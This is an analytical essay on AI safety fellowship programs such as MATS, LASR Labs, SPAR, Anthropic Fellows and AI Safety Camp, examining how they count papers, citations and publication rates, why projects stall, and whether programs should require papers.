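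People outside the cohort contributed to most of the six papers in this section. Krueger joined the camp's paper after the preprint. The LASR paper has six authors, one more than a full team of four and its supervisor, so at least one author probably came from elsewhere. Some projects belong to more than one program. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program jointly produced a benchmark of 405 hacked blockchain contracts, on which AI agents found ways to steal $4.6 million in simulation. Both organisations present the benchmark as their fellows' work, so adding up their lists would count it twice.

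The fellows often had research experience already. Cunningham had been through AI Safety Camp, where his team's work on another subject ended as a blog post. David Chanin, the first author of the absorption paper, is a co-author with Bloom of SAELens, a widely used software library for training and studying SAEs. A beginner would have needed several of the eleven weeks to learn such tools.

Mentors were sometimes recent fellows. Bloom was a fellow under Neel Nanda in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort and was supervising at LASR Labs by July 2024. Lee Sharkey co-authored the camp's paper on goal misgeneralization and was the last author of Cunningham's paper two years later. Panickssery has since mentored at SPAR and MATS. LASR Labs now lists Satvik Golechha, one of Bloom's co-authors on the absorption paper, among its supervisors.

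## How many papers do the programs report, and what do the figures count?

MATS reports the largest total, with 631 fellows producing more than 220 papers since late 2021 (*Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, its home page in autumn 2026). Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. SPAR says only that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints. Nobody can rank the programs from these figures because each one counts something different.

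Six questions help to sort such claims out:

- Is the figure a share of fellows or a share of projects?
- Does a preprint or a forum post count, or must reviewers have accepted the paper?
- If reviewers accepted it, was that for a workshop or the main conference?
- Who is missing, such as alumni who ignored a survey or cohorts the program leaves out?
- How long had fellows had to publish by the time of the count?
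- How many of the authors were fellows, and does another program claim the same paper?

The table gives answers to most of these questions for the main claims. The figure for Anthropic's first cohort is its planned size, and the 2025 survey percentages combine separate figures for each cohort.

| Claim | Unit | Least that counts | Size of group | Time to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026: 220+ papers | Papers | Not defined | 631 fellows | Months to nearly 5 years |
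| Anthropic, by January 2026: over 80% produced papers | Fellows | A paper, reviewed or not | Probably 10–15 | Under a year |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026: over 65% published work | Fellows | "Published work" | 200+ | Up to about 19 months |
| LASR Labs, 2023: four of five accepted | Teams | Workshop paper | 5 teams | Not stated |
| LASR Labs, 2024: all five accepted | Papers | Workshop paper | 5 papers | About 5 months |
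| LASR Labs, spring 2025: half accepted | Papers | Apparently a main-conference paper | Not stated | Under a year |
| SPAR, late 2025: "most projects" | Projects | Preprint | Not stated | Not stated |
| MATS survey, 2024: 68% published | Fellows who replied | Forum post | 72 of about 157 | Under a year to over 2 years |
| MATS survey, 2025: 64% published, 33% at a top conference | Fellows who replied | Any "publication" | 106 | Weeks to about 2 years |

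### How the MATS total has grown

MATS updates its totals with almost every call for applications. The last column divides papers by fellows, using the rounded-down numbers that MATS gives.

| Source | Fellows | Papers | Citations | h-index | Papers per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call closing 18 January 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | 0.34 |
| MATS, guide for applicants, about January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 | 0.32 |
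| MATS, call closing 7 June 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | Not stated | 0.38 |
| MATS, call closing 6 September 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | Not stated | 0.34 |
| MATS home page, autumn 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 | 0.35 |

MATS's figures sometimes differ between its pages. In late 2026, its application page still listed 215 papers and 17,000 citations, with the same h-index of 59.

The number of fellows rises by roughly one cohort at a time, from 446 to 527 to 631. By August it apparently included the summer 2026 fellows, who were still in the program or had only just finished. Each new cohort therefore lowers the number of papers per fellow before its members have had time to publish. Dividing the latest 220 papers by the 446 fellows in the January call gives 0.49, which is too high because newer fellows wrote some of those papers. The true figure for those 446 people is between 0.34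 and 0.49.

MATS also does not make clear what it counts as a paper. Its home page calls the same total "research papers" in one sentence and "research publications" in the next. Its list of fellows' research includes experimental papers as well as an essay, *When the farm doesn't need its cattle*, about sharing wealth in an economy where AI has replaced human labour. The list gives authors and dates but no venues, so readers would have to look up each paper to find out whether a conference had accepted it.

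### Why 0.34 papers per fellow can mean that most fellows published

The January figures of 150 papers and 446 fellows work out to about 0.34 papers per fellow. That would mean about a third of fellows had published if every paper had exactly one fellow as an author and no fellow had two papers, but most research in these programs doesn't meet those conditions.

A program can produce few papers per fellow even when every fellow's team has a paper accepted. In LASR's 2024 cohort, five teams each produced one paper, and all five were accepted. If the teams had three or four members, as they do now, 15 to 20 fellows wrote those papers. That is 0.25 to 0.33 papers per fellow, slightly fewer than at MATS.

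In general:

share of fellows with a paper = papers per fellow × average number of fellows on each paper ÷ average number of papers per published fellow

MATS's list of research provides rough values for the last two quantities. In late 2026 it had 26 entries, 25 of which named at least one fellow. Fellows filled 42 author places on those 25 papers, or 1.68 per paper. Four fellows appeared twice, so there were 38 different fellows, with an average of 1.11 papers each. If all 150 papers in the January total followed the same pattern, the share of fellows with a paper would be 0.34 × 1.68 ÷ 1.11, or about 51%.

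This is only an illustration. Most of the 25 papers date from September 2026 or later, and more fellows would appear two or three times in a longer list, which would lower the share. But the result is not far from the 56% of fellows in cohorts 5 to 9 who had at least one publication in the tracker that *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used.

Papers per fellow also doesn't show how many fellows finished without a paper. The same 150 papers could come from 75 fellows who each wrote two alone, which would mean 17% of fellows published, or from separate teams of three, which would mean nearly all did. A program that wants to tell applicants their chances of publishing should give the share of each cohort that has published and how long each cohort has had to publish.

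### How credit is shared when a paper has many authors

MATS counts a paper once, no matter how many of its authors were fellows. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which MATS features on its home page, has 19 authors, one of whom was a fellow. *AgentTime*, a test of whether AI agents can judge how long they have been working, was written by one fellow and one other author.

The 25 papers on MATS's list show how much the counting rule matters:

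| Rule | Papers credited to fellows |
|---|---|
| Any paper with a fellow among its authors | 25 |
| Only papers with a fellow as the first-named author | 19 |
| Each paper divided equally among its authors | About 9 |

The first-author count is the most informative for someone deciding whether to apply, because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. A fellow is first author on about three quarters of the listed papers, which is impressive. Dividing credit equally gives too little to fellows who did most of the work, but it shows that people outside the program filled about 70% of the author slots.

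It can be unclear who was a fellow. MATS names Alex Cloud as a fellow on a December 2026 paper about hidden tendencies in language models, but not on an October paper about reward hacking he also co-authored. Cloud was a joint first author on *Subliminal Learning* as an Anthropic fellow, so his work could reasonably appear in more than one program's total.

The two programs also credit their shared study of blockchain contracts differently. MATS names Winnie Xiao as its fellow, while Anthropic credits Xiao and Cole Killian.

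### What citation totals and the h-index hide

MATS also reports how often other researchers cite its fellows' papers, using a citation total and an h-index. The total adds up the citations to every paper. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, so MATS's h-index of 59 means that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each.

These two numbers limit how evenly the citations can be spread. Each of the 161 papers outside the top 59 has at most 59 citations, so together they have at most 161 × 59 = 9,499. The top 59, just over a quarter of the 220 papers, must therefore have at least 9,500 or so of the 19,000 citations, which is half of the total.

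The actual concentration of citations is almost certainly greater, because many of the papers are only a few months old. If the other 161 papers average 15 citations each, the top 59 have 87% of all citations.

Citation counts vary widely between papers. MATS lists 331 citations, nearly four times the average of 86, for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues), which looked for individual neurons in language models that respond to particular features of a text. It lists 53 for *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues), which used models of board games to judge how well sparse autoencoders work. That paper is successful by most standards, but it has too few citations to count towards an h-index of 59. MATS lists no citations for *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso), a newer set of artificial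 data for testing sparse autoencoders.

The h-index can count a paper with 60 citations the same as one with 2,000. The citation total can be dominated by a few papers, since a program could reach 19,000 citations with three famous papers and 217 that nobody cited. MATS's h-index rules out anything that extreme, so it is useful to report both figures. Neither figure allows a fair comparison between programs of different sizes. For example, a program with ten papers can't have an h-index above ten, however good the papers are.

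Citation totals also keep rising without any new research. Between the calls that closed in June and September 2026, MATS's total rose by 4,700 citations while its list grew by about 15 papers. Those papers would have needed over 300 citations each within a few months to account for the rise, so nearly all of it must have come from older papers or from corrections to the list. Researchers are also writing far more papers, each with its own references. A jump from 7,400 to 19,000 citations in under a year is therefore weak evidence of whether recent cohorts are doing better work than earlier ones.

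In an announcement for its summer 2026 program, MATS linked its citation total to a public Google Scholar profile. Such profiles normally list each paper's citation count, so readers can check how much of the total comes from the top few. MATS could make this easier by publishing the median citation count for papers of the same age, which one heavily cited paper would barely affect.

### Anthropic: from over 80% to over 65%

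Anthropic's first figure was that over 80% of fellows had produced papers. In its job advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it applied this figure to "our previous cohorts". The University of Chicago's later listing narrows this to "one of our earlier cohorts", and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the figure for the first cohort only.

Anthropic had planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people. If it kept to the plan, over 80% means between nine and thirteen fellows, and one more or one fewer would move the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. The first fellows also had six months, compared with four now. Their result was excellent, though it fell short of Anthropic's goal of a first-author or joint first-author paper for everyone. The cohort was also too small to predict much about a program with over 200 fellows.

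The newer figure, over 65%, represents at least 130 people, so it describes the whole program much more reliably, but it counts more kinds of work. Anthropic now writes that fellows have "published work from their fellowship", and its examples include a release of open-source software for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer. That release had a paper behind it, but a fellow with only a software tool or a post on Anthropic's research blog might count too. The definition does exclude anything fellows published on other subjects, a distinction MATS's tracker doesn't make.

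The rate could have dropped from 80% to 65% even if later fellows did just as well, because the newest fellows may not have had time to publish. Anthropic published the newer figure before an application deadline of 18 October 2026. Fellows who started in July had not finished their four months by then, and Anthropic had expected another cohort to start in late September or October. If the rate for fellows with enough time is still 80%, about 38 new fellows who have published nothing, out of 200 in total, would lower the overall rate to 65%. That many new fellows is quite plausible with several cohorts a year, although Anthropic doesn't say whether its total includes fellows still in the program.

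Separate figures for each cohort would settle the matter. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 130 or more fellows have had a paper accepted at a conference, perhaps because their findings already reach many readers through the company's blog.

### LASR Labs: few papers but a clearer standard

LASR Labs has the clearest record, mainly because every team has to write a paper and the program reports how many were accepted. In its call for summer 2025, it reported that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. The following year it reported that NeurIPS had accepted half the papers from spring 2025. This seems to mean the main conference, because LASR gives the figure as an example of papers at "top ML conferences".

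The standard rose between the 100% and 50% results. Getting half of a cohort's papers into the main conference is a much bigger achievement than getting all of them into workshops. The 2023 figure includes both workshop and main-conference papers, and LASR doesn't say how many of the four were at ICLR.

The 2023 and 2024 results cover only ten papers, and nine acceptances out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. LASR doesn't give the number of papers for spring 2025. If exactly half were accepted, it may have been two out of four or three out of six. With numbers this small, one reviewer's change of mind could have altered the percentage considerably.

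LASR also mentions an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025 in the same sentence as the spring 2025 cohort, but this was presumably the feature absorption paper from the summer 2024 cohort. LASR had counted that paper among its five workshop papers from 2024, and it reached the main conference a year later. The other four may also have been accepted at conferences later, so "all five at workshops" describes the first few months after the program and may not be the final result.

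Programs can also choose which cohorts to mention. LASR ran another cohort from July to October 2025 but gave no acceptance rate for it when advertising the summer 2026 program the next spring, possibly because papers submitted to ICML in January were still under review. Applicants can still check whether a list of successes leaves out any cohorts. Programs could help by reporting on every cohort the same length of time after it ends, including those with papers still under review.

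LASR's figures count papers, and each paper gives three or four people a publication. A 50% acceptance rate means that about half the fellows in that cohort have a NeurIPS paper, which each shares with two or three others. A fellow applying for a research job will still have to explain which part was theirs.

### Is there a count behind SPAR's "most projects"?

On its home page in late 2025, Kairos, which organises SPAR, reported that the program had supported more than 800 people and led to more than 50 publications. That is about one publication for every sixteen people, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

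As with MATS, judging a claim about projects requires counting projects rather than people. Kairos reports 80 projects and 309 fellows for the fall 2025 round, or about 3.9 fellows per project. If earlier rounds had teams of that size, 800 people would have worked on about 207 projects, and 50 publications would mean that roughly a quarter of projects led to one.

The publication rate is higher without the fall 2025 fellows, who would have had little or no time to publish. An estimated 490 people in earlier rounds worked on about 127 projects, and about 39% of those projects led to a publication.

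Both statements could be true. The "more than 50" figure may be well out of date, or Kairos may have counted only accepted papers, while SPAR's claim includes preprints. Kairos took over SPAR in 2025 and may have missed some papers from earlier rounds, even if it included participants from those rounds in the 800. The 800 may also include mentors, which would mean fewer projects than this estimate assumes.

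The claim that most SPAR projects lead to a paper or preprint has also become harder to support. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 alone, which would bring the total to about 340. The claim would then require around 170 papers or preprints, more than three times the published count. A list of projects with links to their outputs would show applicants whether the claim is true and which kinds of project tend to finish.

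Even if the lower estimates are right, a paper from a quarter of SPAR's projects might be a respectable result, because its fellows work part-time and many have no research experience. But an applicant who reads "most projects" will expect better odds.

### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%.

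MATS's 68% includes forum posts, so its closeness to Anthropic's 65% doesn't show that the two programs perform equally well. MATS named some of the conference and journal papers but didn't give the share of alumni who had one.

Roughly 49 of the 72 respondents (68%) had published. The rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. People with a publication to report are probably more willing to fill in a form about their career progress, so the true rate was probably somewhat below 68%.

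MATS also reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is presumably 78% of those with a publication, since only 68% of respondents had published. That would be about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

MATS also asked alumni about other effects. Ten percent said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and only 8% thought it had made the work much better. These answers suggest that the program mainly affected whether people did the research at all, which makes sense for newcomers who might otherwise have been studying or working in another field.

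The 78% is weaker evidence than it appears, because "possibly" covers everything from a remote chance to an even one, and MATS doesn't say how many alumni chose it over "probably". Alumni also have to imagine what they would otherwise have done with those months, and people who enjoyed a program may give it too much credit. Some alumni would no doubt have written something else, perhaps equally good, with another supervisor.

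### What the 2025 survey adds

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* breaks down the answers of the 106 respondents from cohort 4 onwards. Its percentages for each cohort imply that about 68 of these respondents (64%) had a publication since MATS and about 35 (33%) had a paper at a top conference.

The second figure comes closest to a main-conference publication rate for MATS as a whole. It suggests that about half of the respondents who had published anything had a paper at a top conference. However, the analysis doesn't list which conferences count as top-tier, and a respondent may have counted a NeurIPS workshop paper.

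A third of the respondents, 33 people, had also had very little time to publish, because they came from the summer 2025 cohort, which had barely finished its main program or was still in an extension. Excluding that cohort raises the share with any publication to 77% and the share with a top-conference paper to 40%.

According to the analysis, the survey was opt-in and successful, engaged alumni were more likely to respond, so it sensibly treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. But it also counts a blank answer as a "no", which can lower the figures. A respondent with three papers who skipped the question would appear to have none.

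The tracker provides a rough check on the effect of opt-in bias. In cohorts 6 and 7, 74% and 73% of survey respondents reported a publication, and by May 2026 the tracker listed one for 76% and 77% of all fellows in those cohorts. The respondents reached similar rates at least seven months earlier, so they may well have been more productive than their peers, but the difference doesn't look large. The gap is wider in cohort 5, where all ten respondents had published, compared with 65% of the cohort in the tracker.

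## What happens to projects that do not become papers?

Many of these projects become forum posts or software, some stay private, and a few are taken over by other people. Others are dropped, but none of the six main programs appears to publish a count of abandoned projects. The best evidence comes from AI Safety Camp's public list of outputs and a few candid retrospectives by organisers.

A project without a paper may have ended in one of four ways:

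- The team released it as a forum post or as code.
- The team finished it but kept the results private.
- Somebody else took it over.
- The team dropped it.

Programs keep some record of posts and code, but almost none of projects that release nothing. AI Safety Camp lists posts and code by team. MATS found that about 75% of the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension had released something, counting posts and code along with papers. It doesn't report how many of the other nine or so were still writing, had handed their work on or had given up.

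Abandoned projects would be hard to count, even for a program that tried. AI Safety Camp's coordinator, replying to an outside researcher's essay, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, estimated that at least half the teams in that year's online edition had ended up exploring different angles from the ones their mentors planned. A strict count would include all those plans as abandoned projects, even though the teams kept working.

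### What AI Safety Camp's teams produced

The camp's spreadsheet covers its first nine editions, from 2018 to 2024. The table leaves out one repeated entry.

| Editions | Papers | Software | Posts and similar | Promised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Posts outnumber papers by almost four to one, and two of the 14 papers were still drafts. But one team could write several posts, so counting projects is fairer. The first five editions have entries for 22 team projects, and five of these led to a paper, two at main conferences, two at workshops and one in a journal. A sixth project, on AI systems that balance several objectives, produced a post at the fifth camp and another at the sixth before its paper came out in a journal. Someone counting after the fifth camp would have recorded it as a project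 without a paper.

Notes beside the entries show that some work continued long after the camp. Three of the four members of a team studying goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal, kept working together after the fourth camp ended. An organiser thought one of them would probably have written about as much without the camp. Only about a quarter of the work on a post from the first camp took place during the camp.

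The notes include one clear case of withheld results. A team at the fourth camp surveyed researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The team posted about the survey on LessWrong, but it worried about bad publicity and shared the full results only with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere.

A list of outputs leaves out teams that produced nothing, but a missing entry is weak evidence that a team gave up. Fourteen teams took part in the eighth AI Safety Camp in 2023, and ten of them have an entry. At least three of the other four had produced some work by the time the camp published summaries of the teams' projects. One had tested whether language models' explanations match their answers and promised a write-up. Another had proposed a way for AI systems to learn people's preferences without being misled by their habit of accepting default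 options. The third had drafted text for European safety standards under the EU's AI Act.

The ninth camp is harder to judge because five of its sixteen listed teams have only a placeholder, such as "drafting" or a suggestion to follow the project lead on LessWrong. Some of them may have published since, but nobody seems to have kept the spreadsheet up to date. It has nothing from later camps, and it still links to the preprint of the paper that Domenic Rosati's team presented at NeurIPS in December 2024.

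### What PIBBSS's 2022 fellows had not published

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a three-month summer fellowship for researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy, most of whom work with a mentor in AI alignment. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows. PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of them had made interesting progress. When a reader asked why its retrospective didn't link to their work, the organisers replied that a lot of it was still unpublished.

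Projects reportedly remained unpublished for several reasons. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts or wanted to develop the work further, while others were checking whether publication might be harmful. A few projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's research and might never need a public version. The organisers considered the lack of publication justifiable in some cases, especially when a promising project had turned into a long collaboration.

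They were less happy about another cause. They suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for something like a paper when a forum post would have been quicker, so other researchers saw and criticised less of the work during the fellowship. A fellow who attempts a paper may share nothing publicly for months, and nothing at all if they run out of time.

It is hard to tell how much came out later. LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page, which collects forum posts about the program, includes two from summer 2022 by Daniel Herrmann, a fellow that year. None of the later posts is clearly from his cohort, but the page wouldn't include journal articles or untagged posts. One plan that did work out was for a workshop on AI risk at ALife 2023, a conference on artificial life. A 2022 fellow was organising it, and PIBBSS later reported that an alumnus had helped lead one there.

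### Why projects stall

Some projects reach the end of the program without a result. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small program in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they behave. The program's organiser attributes the lack of papers after three months mainly to not having results yet.

The four Dovetail fellows had worked about 1,000 paid hours by mid-February, close to what a small LASR team works between choosing a project and the ICLR deadline. But they had four different projects, so each project got only about 250 hours, and much of that went on learning the background. The organiser couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. The fellows published four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces on LessWrong. The organiser extended the fellowship by four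 months.

Other projects end when the original idea turns out to be flawed. One team at the eighth camp examined a plan to make a language model more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The team found fundamental problems and published its conclusions online. That is a good outcome for three months' work, though a conference reviewer might not have been interested in problems with a method few people had heard of.

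Supervision can also fail. The leader of the eighth camp's largest team fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The eleven participants still made progress on six projects, with regular advice from an outside collaborator experienced in prompting language models, but the spreadsheet lists only two posts from them, both in the same series. In SPAR's first round, the organisers largely left projects alone during the semester. They admitted in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* that this made it harder to notice which projects were going off track.

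A lack of money may keep some projects from becoming papers, but the documented cases are weak evidence for this. SPAR's first round had no funding and couldn't immediately reimburse participants for computing costs. A team at the second camp reached the final round of a grant competition but was turned down, and its only listed output is software. Neither account lists a lack of money as the reason a project ended.

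There is even less evidence about projects that end because people start a new job or go back to university. PIBBSS noticed that fellows' academic and professional commitments sometimes reduced the time they gave their projects. A part-time team could easily stop working without ever deciding to, but people who have moved on have little reason to write a post-mortem. The public record therefore probably underrepresents projects that ended because someone got busy, compared with those that failed for intellectual reasons.

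### The missed handover at MATS

MATS thought an introduction could have saved several weeks for the new fellows extending an earlier fellow's work. If "several" means three, that is a quarter of a twelve-week program.

The previous fellow could have told them which experiments had failed and which parts of the code were unreliable, which finished papers usually leave out. This kind of conversation matters even more for unfinished projects, which may have no paper at all. Fellows in the 2024 extension also asked for help with storing experimental results and managing software within a team. If the first fellow had trouble with these tasks, a successor would too.

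MATS thought introductions were feasible when the same research manager had handled both projects, but difficult across whole cohorts. It suggested tracking past and current projects in more detail, and expected mentors to point fellows to relevant earlier work. The task has become harder since then, with about 120 offers in summer 2026 alone. MATS's public list of research helps a new fellow find completed papers, but not someone who spent two months on the same question and wrote nothing.

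The draft text for European standards is an example of a planned handover. The team knew from the start who would use the work and in what format. Its leader and some of its outside collaborators already sat on the committee writing the standards, so they could propose the text themselves. The team also planned a second phase, open to new contributors, to run until the end of 2023.

### Which remedies seem to work

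PIBBSS made the most thorough attempt to get more out of its projects. In 2023, it had fellows submit reports on their goal, plan and progress at the start, middle and end of the program. The reports included a "pre-mortem", in which fellows imagine that the project has failed and explain why. The program ended with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

The organisers thought these changes improved both the amount and the quality of the fellows' research. In their complete list of the 18 fellows' projects, only one entry reads "no written work submitted". Their unusual honesty about that project makes the other 17 entries more believable. However, "written work" could mean a rough draft, and the organisers marked only one project, a paper on legal liability for AI risks, as published.

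The reports probably don't deserve all the credit, because the 2023 fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows and spent six weeks working together in Prague. The following year, PIBBSS again saw more publication-ready work, but the fellows were again more senior. PIBBSS still listed more structured support after the fellowship among the things it needed to improve.

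A presentation day takes less work than a paper, and it requires fellows to explain what they found by a fixed date, even if they have no paper. Someone in the audience may also want to continue the work. SPAR (2025) reports that its online event in May 2025 showed more than 40 projects. Conference deadlines could give fellows who have already left a similar date to work toward. After its 2024 extension, MATS recommended matching milestones to conference deadlines, but it hasn't published a comparison of projects with and without such milestones.

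Further funding helps only if the project mainly needs time, and fellows who leave MATS without an extension often publish anyway. Independent grants may also change, because the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Dovetail and many early MATS extensions, is closing. Its parent organisation is launching a Transformative AI Fund that also focuses mainly on AI safety and governance.

A handover note would have helped at MATS, but none of these retrospectives mentions one. A page would be enough to say where the code and data are, what the team tried, why it stopped and whom to ask. A program could also name one person to answer questions for the next year. Writing the note might take half a day, or ten days across twenty projects. Even if only one of those twenty found a successor, and the note saved that successor three weeks (fifteen working days), the notes would save more time than they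 took to write.

Short write-ups of failed projects are also rare, though individuals do publish them. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) presents mostly negative results from a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. BorisTheBrave had stopped these projects early and moved on to others, some of which went better. He wrote up only the failures that still had "something to say", so even this post leaves some out.

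### When stopping is the right decision

MATS includes knowing "when to cease pursuing a line of research" in its definition of research taste. The hours already spent shouldn't affect the decision whether to stop. A fellow should ask whether they would achieve more by spending their remaining hours on this project or on the best alternative.

In the earlier example, a fellow expects a probe to fail on unfamiliar data. Six weeks into a twelve-week program, the fellow finds that it works well. The fellow could spend the remaining 240 hours testing more models in the hope of finding a failure. If a better question is available, it makes more sense to spend one week writing up the result and the other 200 hours on the new question.

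The null result is worth writing up only if the experiment could have detected a failure. The fellow can check by running the same code on a case where other researchers have already shown that probes fail. If the known failure appears, the null result is informative and could save somebody else six weeks. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug, and the fellow shouldn't publish anything yet.

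Stopping also makes sense when another team has already answered the question, or when publishing would do more harm than good. Another reason to stop is that the paper wouldn't be worth reading. Dovetail's organiser thought that someone with the right skills could perhaps have turned the group's material into papers, but that these would mostly waste readers' time. The organiser thought this despite believing that AI safety researchers generally publish too little in academic venues.

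A busy mentor or the end of a stipend is a weaker reason to drop a project, because neither makes the question less interesting. A fellow in that position should look for someone to take over the project before giving up, preferably while the mentor still remembers the details.

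## Should a training program aim for papers at all?

A paper is a sensible goal for full-time fellows who want research jobs and have a mentor who publishes. It suits part-time introductory programs less well, because many participants are still finding out whether they can do research and whether they like it. Neither claim has strong evidence. No program appears to have run similar cohorts with and without a paper requirement, so the available evidence comes from surveys, a public argument about one program and a small commissioned study.

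### What fellows gain from a paper

LASR Labs requires every team to write a paper so that fellows leave with a published result and evidence that they can do research. The requirement also makes it harder to leave a project half-finished. A team that has to write out its method and results will notice a missing control experiment that it could have skipped over in a talk, and may still have time to run it.

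According to LASR, 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but papers may not be the main reason. LASR had already selected these people for the program, and many of them kept working with their supervisors, who knew their ability without needing a publication.

At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety research, making it the most commonly named obstacle, ahead of funding. That share had fallen over the ten-week program, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's program. MATS attributed this difference to the winter fellows concentrating on publishable projects, while the summer fellows more often changed direction or did work they couldn't publish.

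Timing explains some of that 60%, since hardly anyone can get a paper accepted within ten weeks of starting. The survey also measured fellows' fears, which may differ from what employers want. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, but that only 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. At least 20 fellows therefore seemed able to publish such a paper but not to get such an offer. LASR writes that hiring managers often ask for research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. A paper is good evidence of taste only if the fellow helped choose its question.

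Papers also get comments from people outside the program. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, defended peer review in the discussion of an AI Safety Camp funding appeal. He called it a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum standard, at least on subjects that reviewers already care about. He also found attending ICML and NeurIPS very useful for meeting experienced researchers and getting a sense of the field.

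Academic machine learning is more receptive to safety work than it used to be. *You should go to ML conferences* counts about a third of the best-paper awards at one ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. It describes even more noise at conferences than on LessWrong, but suggests there is more to learn in total. A fellow who publishes only on a forum may never reach the researchers doing this safety-relevant work.

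Peer review is a fairly weak check, though. Jessica (2026) reports in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that an independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. That is a small fraction of the several thousand accepted, but reviewers would have caught every case by looking up the references.

A newer problem with workshop reviews is that AI may have written them. *An analysis of AI-generated content* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) used an AI-text detector on submissions to and reviews for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a venue many safety fellows might consider. For the 2026 edition, the detector flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the whole text of 17%. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both an AI-written and a human-written review, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points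 higher on average. The detector only measures style, so some flagged reviewers may have formed their own opinions and used a model to write them up. But a fellow who submits a paper mainly to get expert criticism can no longer count on receiving any.

### What aiming for papers may cost

A deadline may push fellows towards small, safe questions. A fellow with eleven weeks and a compulsory paper may be tempted to test a known method on three more models, because that will produce something to write about whatever the result, while an attempt to define agency mathematically may produce nothing.

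Aiming for papers could plausibly push fellows toward less ambitious or less useful projects, but nobody seems to have measured this. The closest evidence is MATS's remark about the winter 2023–24 fellows, which suggests that fellows consider publication when choosing projects, but doesn't show that the publishable projects were less ambitious or less useful. LASR's feature absorption paper is a counterexample. LASR may avoid part of the problem by having fellows choose from a handful of proposed projects, because a nervous fellow can still pick the least risky project on the list but can't invent a less risky one.

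The time needed to write a paper is easier to estimate. In the hypothetical 480-hour project described earlier, drafting and revision took 180 hours, or 38% of the total. AI Safety Camp asks each participant for about 140 hours in total, so one participant working alone could not finish that much writing even without running any experiments.

Whether writing a paper takes time away from learning depends on the fellow. Someone who has never trained a model probably learns more from running a second experiment than from writing a related-work section. A software engineer who has abandoned several side projects may benefit more from having to finish a project. Writing is also part of a researcher's job, and a mentor's comments on a draft can teach a fellow a lot about what counts as evidence.

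Another objection is that safety research often appears on forums first and gets useful criticism there. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a post about writing for academic audiences, someone who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". This commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from them. Another commenter doubted that conference papers were the best way to reach machine learning researchers, because a blog post without the safety community's jargon might reach about as many of them and would take far less time to write.

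That is a good argument for posting early, but fellows can post early and still write a paper, as Nina Panickssery did. A program that worries, as PIBBSS did, about fellows keeping their work private could ask for a short public post halfway through.

Conferences also suit some subjects better than others. *An alignment journal coming soon*, written by the founders of a planned journal for the field, says that existing journals and conferences serve parts of alignment research but leave significant gaps. A fellow whose work falls into one of those gaps may get poor reviews because no suitable reviewers exist, and then spend months rewriting the paper for people outside its intended audience.

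### The 2024 argument over AI Safety Camp

Kwa defended peer review during a dispute about whether AI Safety Camp deserved funding. In January 2024, the camp had 130 participants and 26 projects in its ninth edition, but no money to pay its organisers. It announced that it would not run a tenth edition unless donors helped. Kwa thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for good reason, and he asked whether anyone had written the case against it.

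Part of his own case was that he found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list of papers from its projects, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. The latest completed edition had 52 participants, so he considered this a poor rate. He also expected the best applicants to choose more prestigious programs such as MATS.

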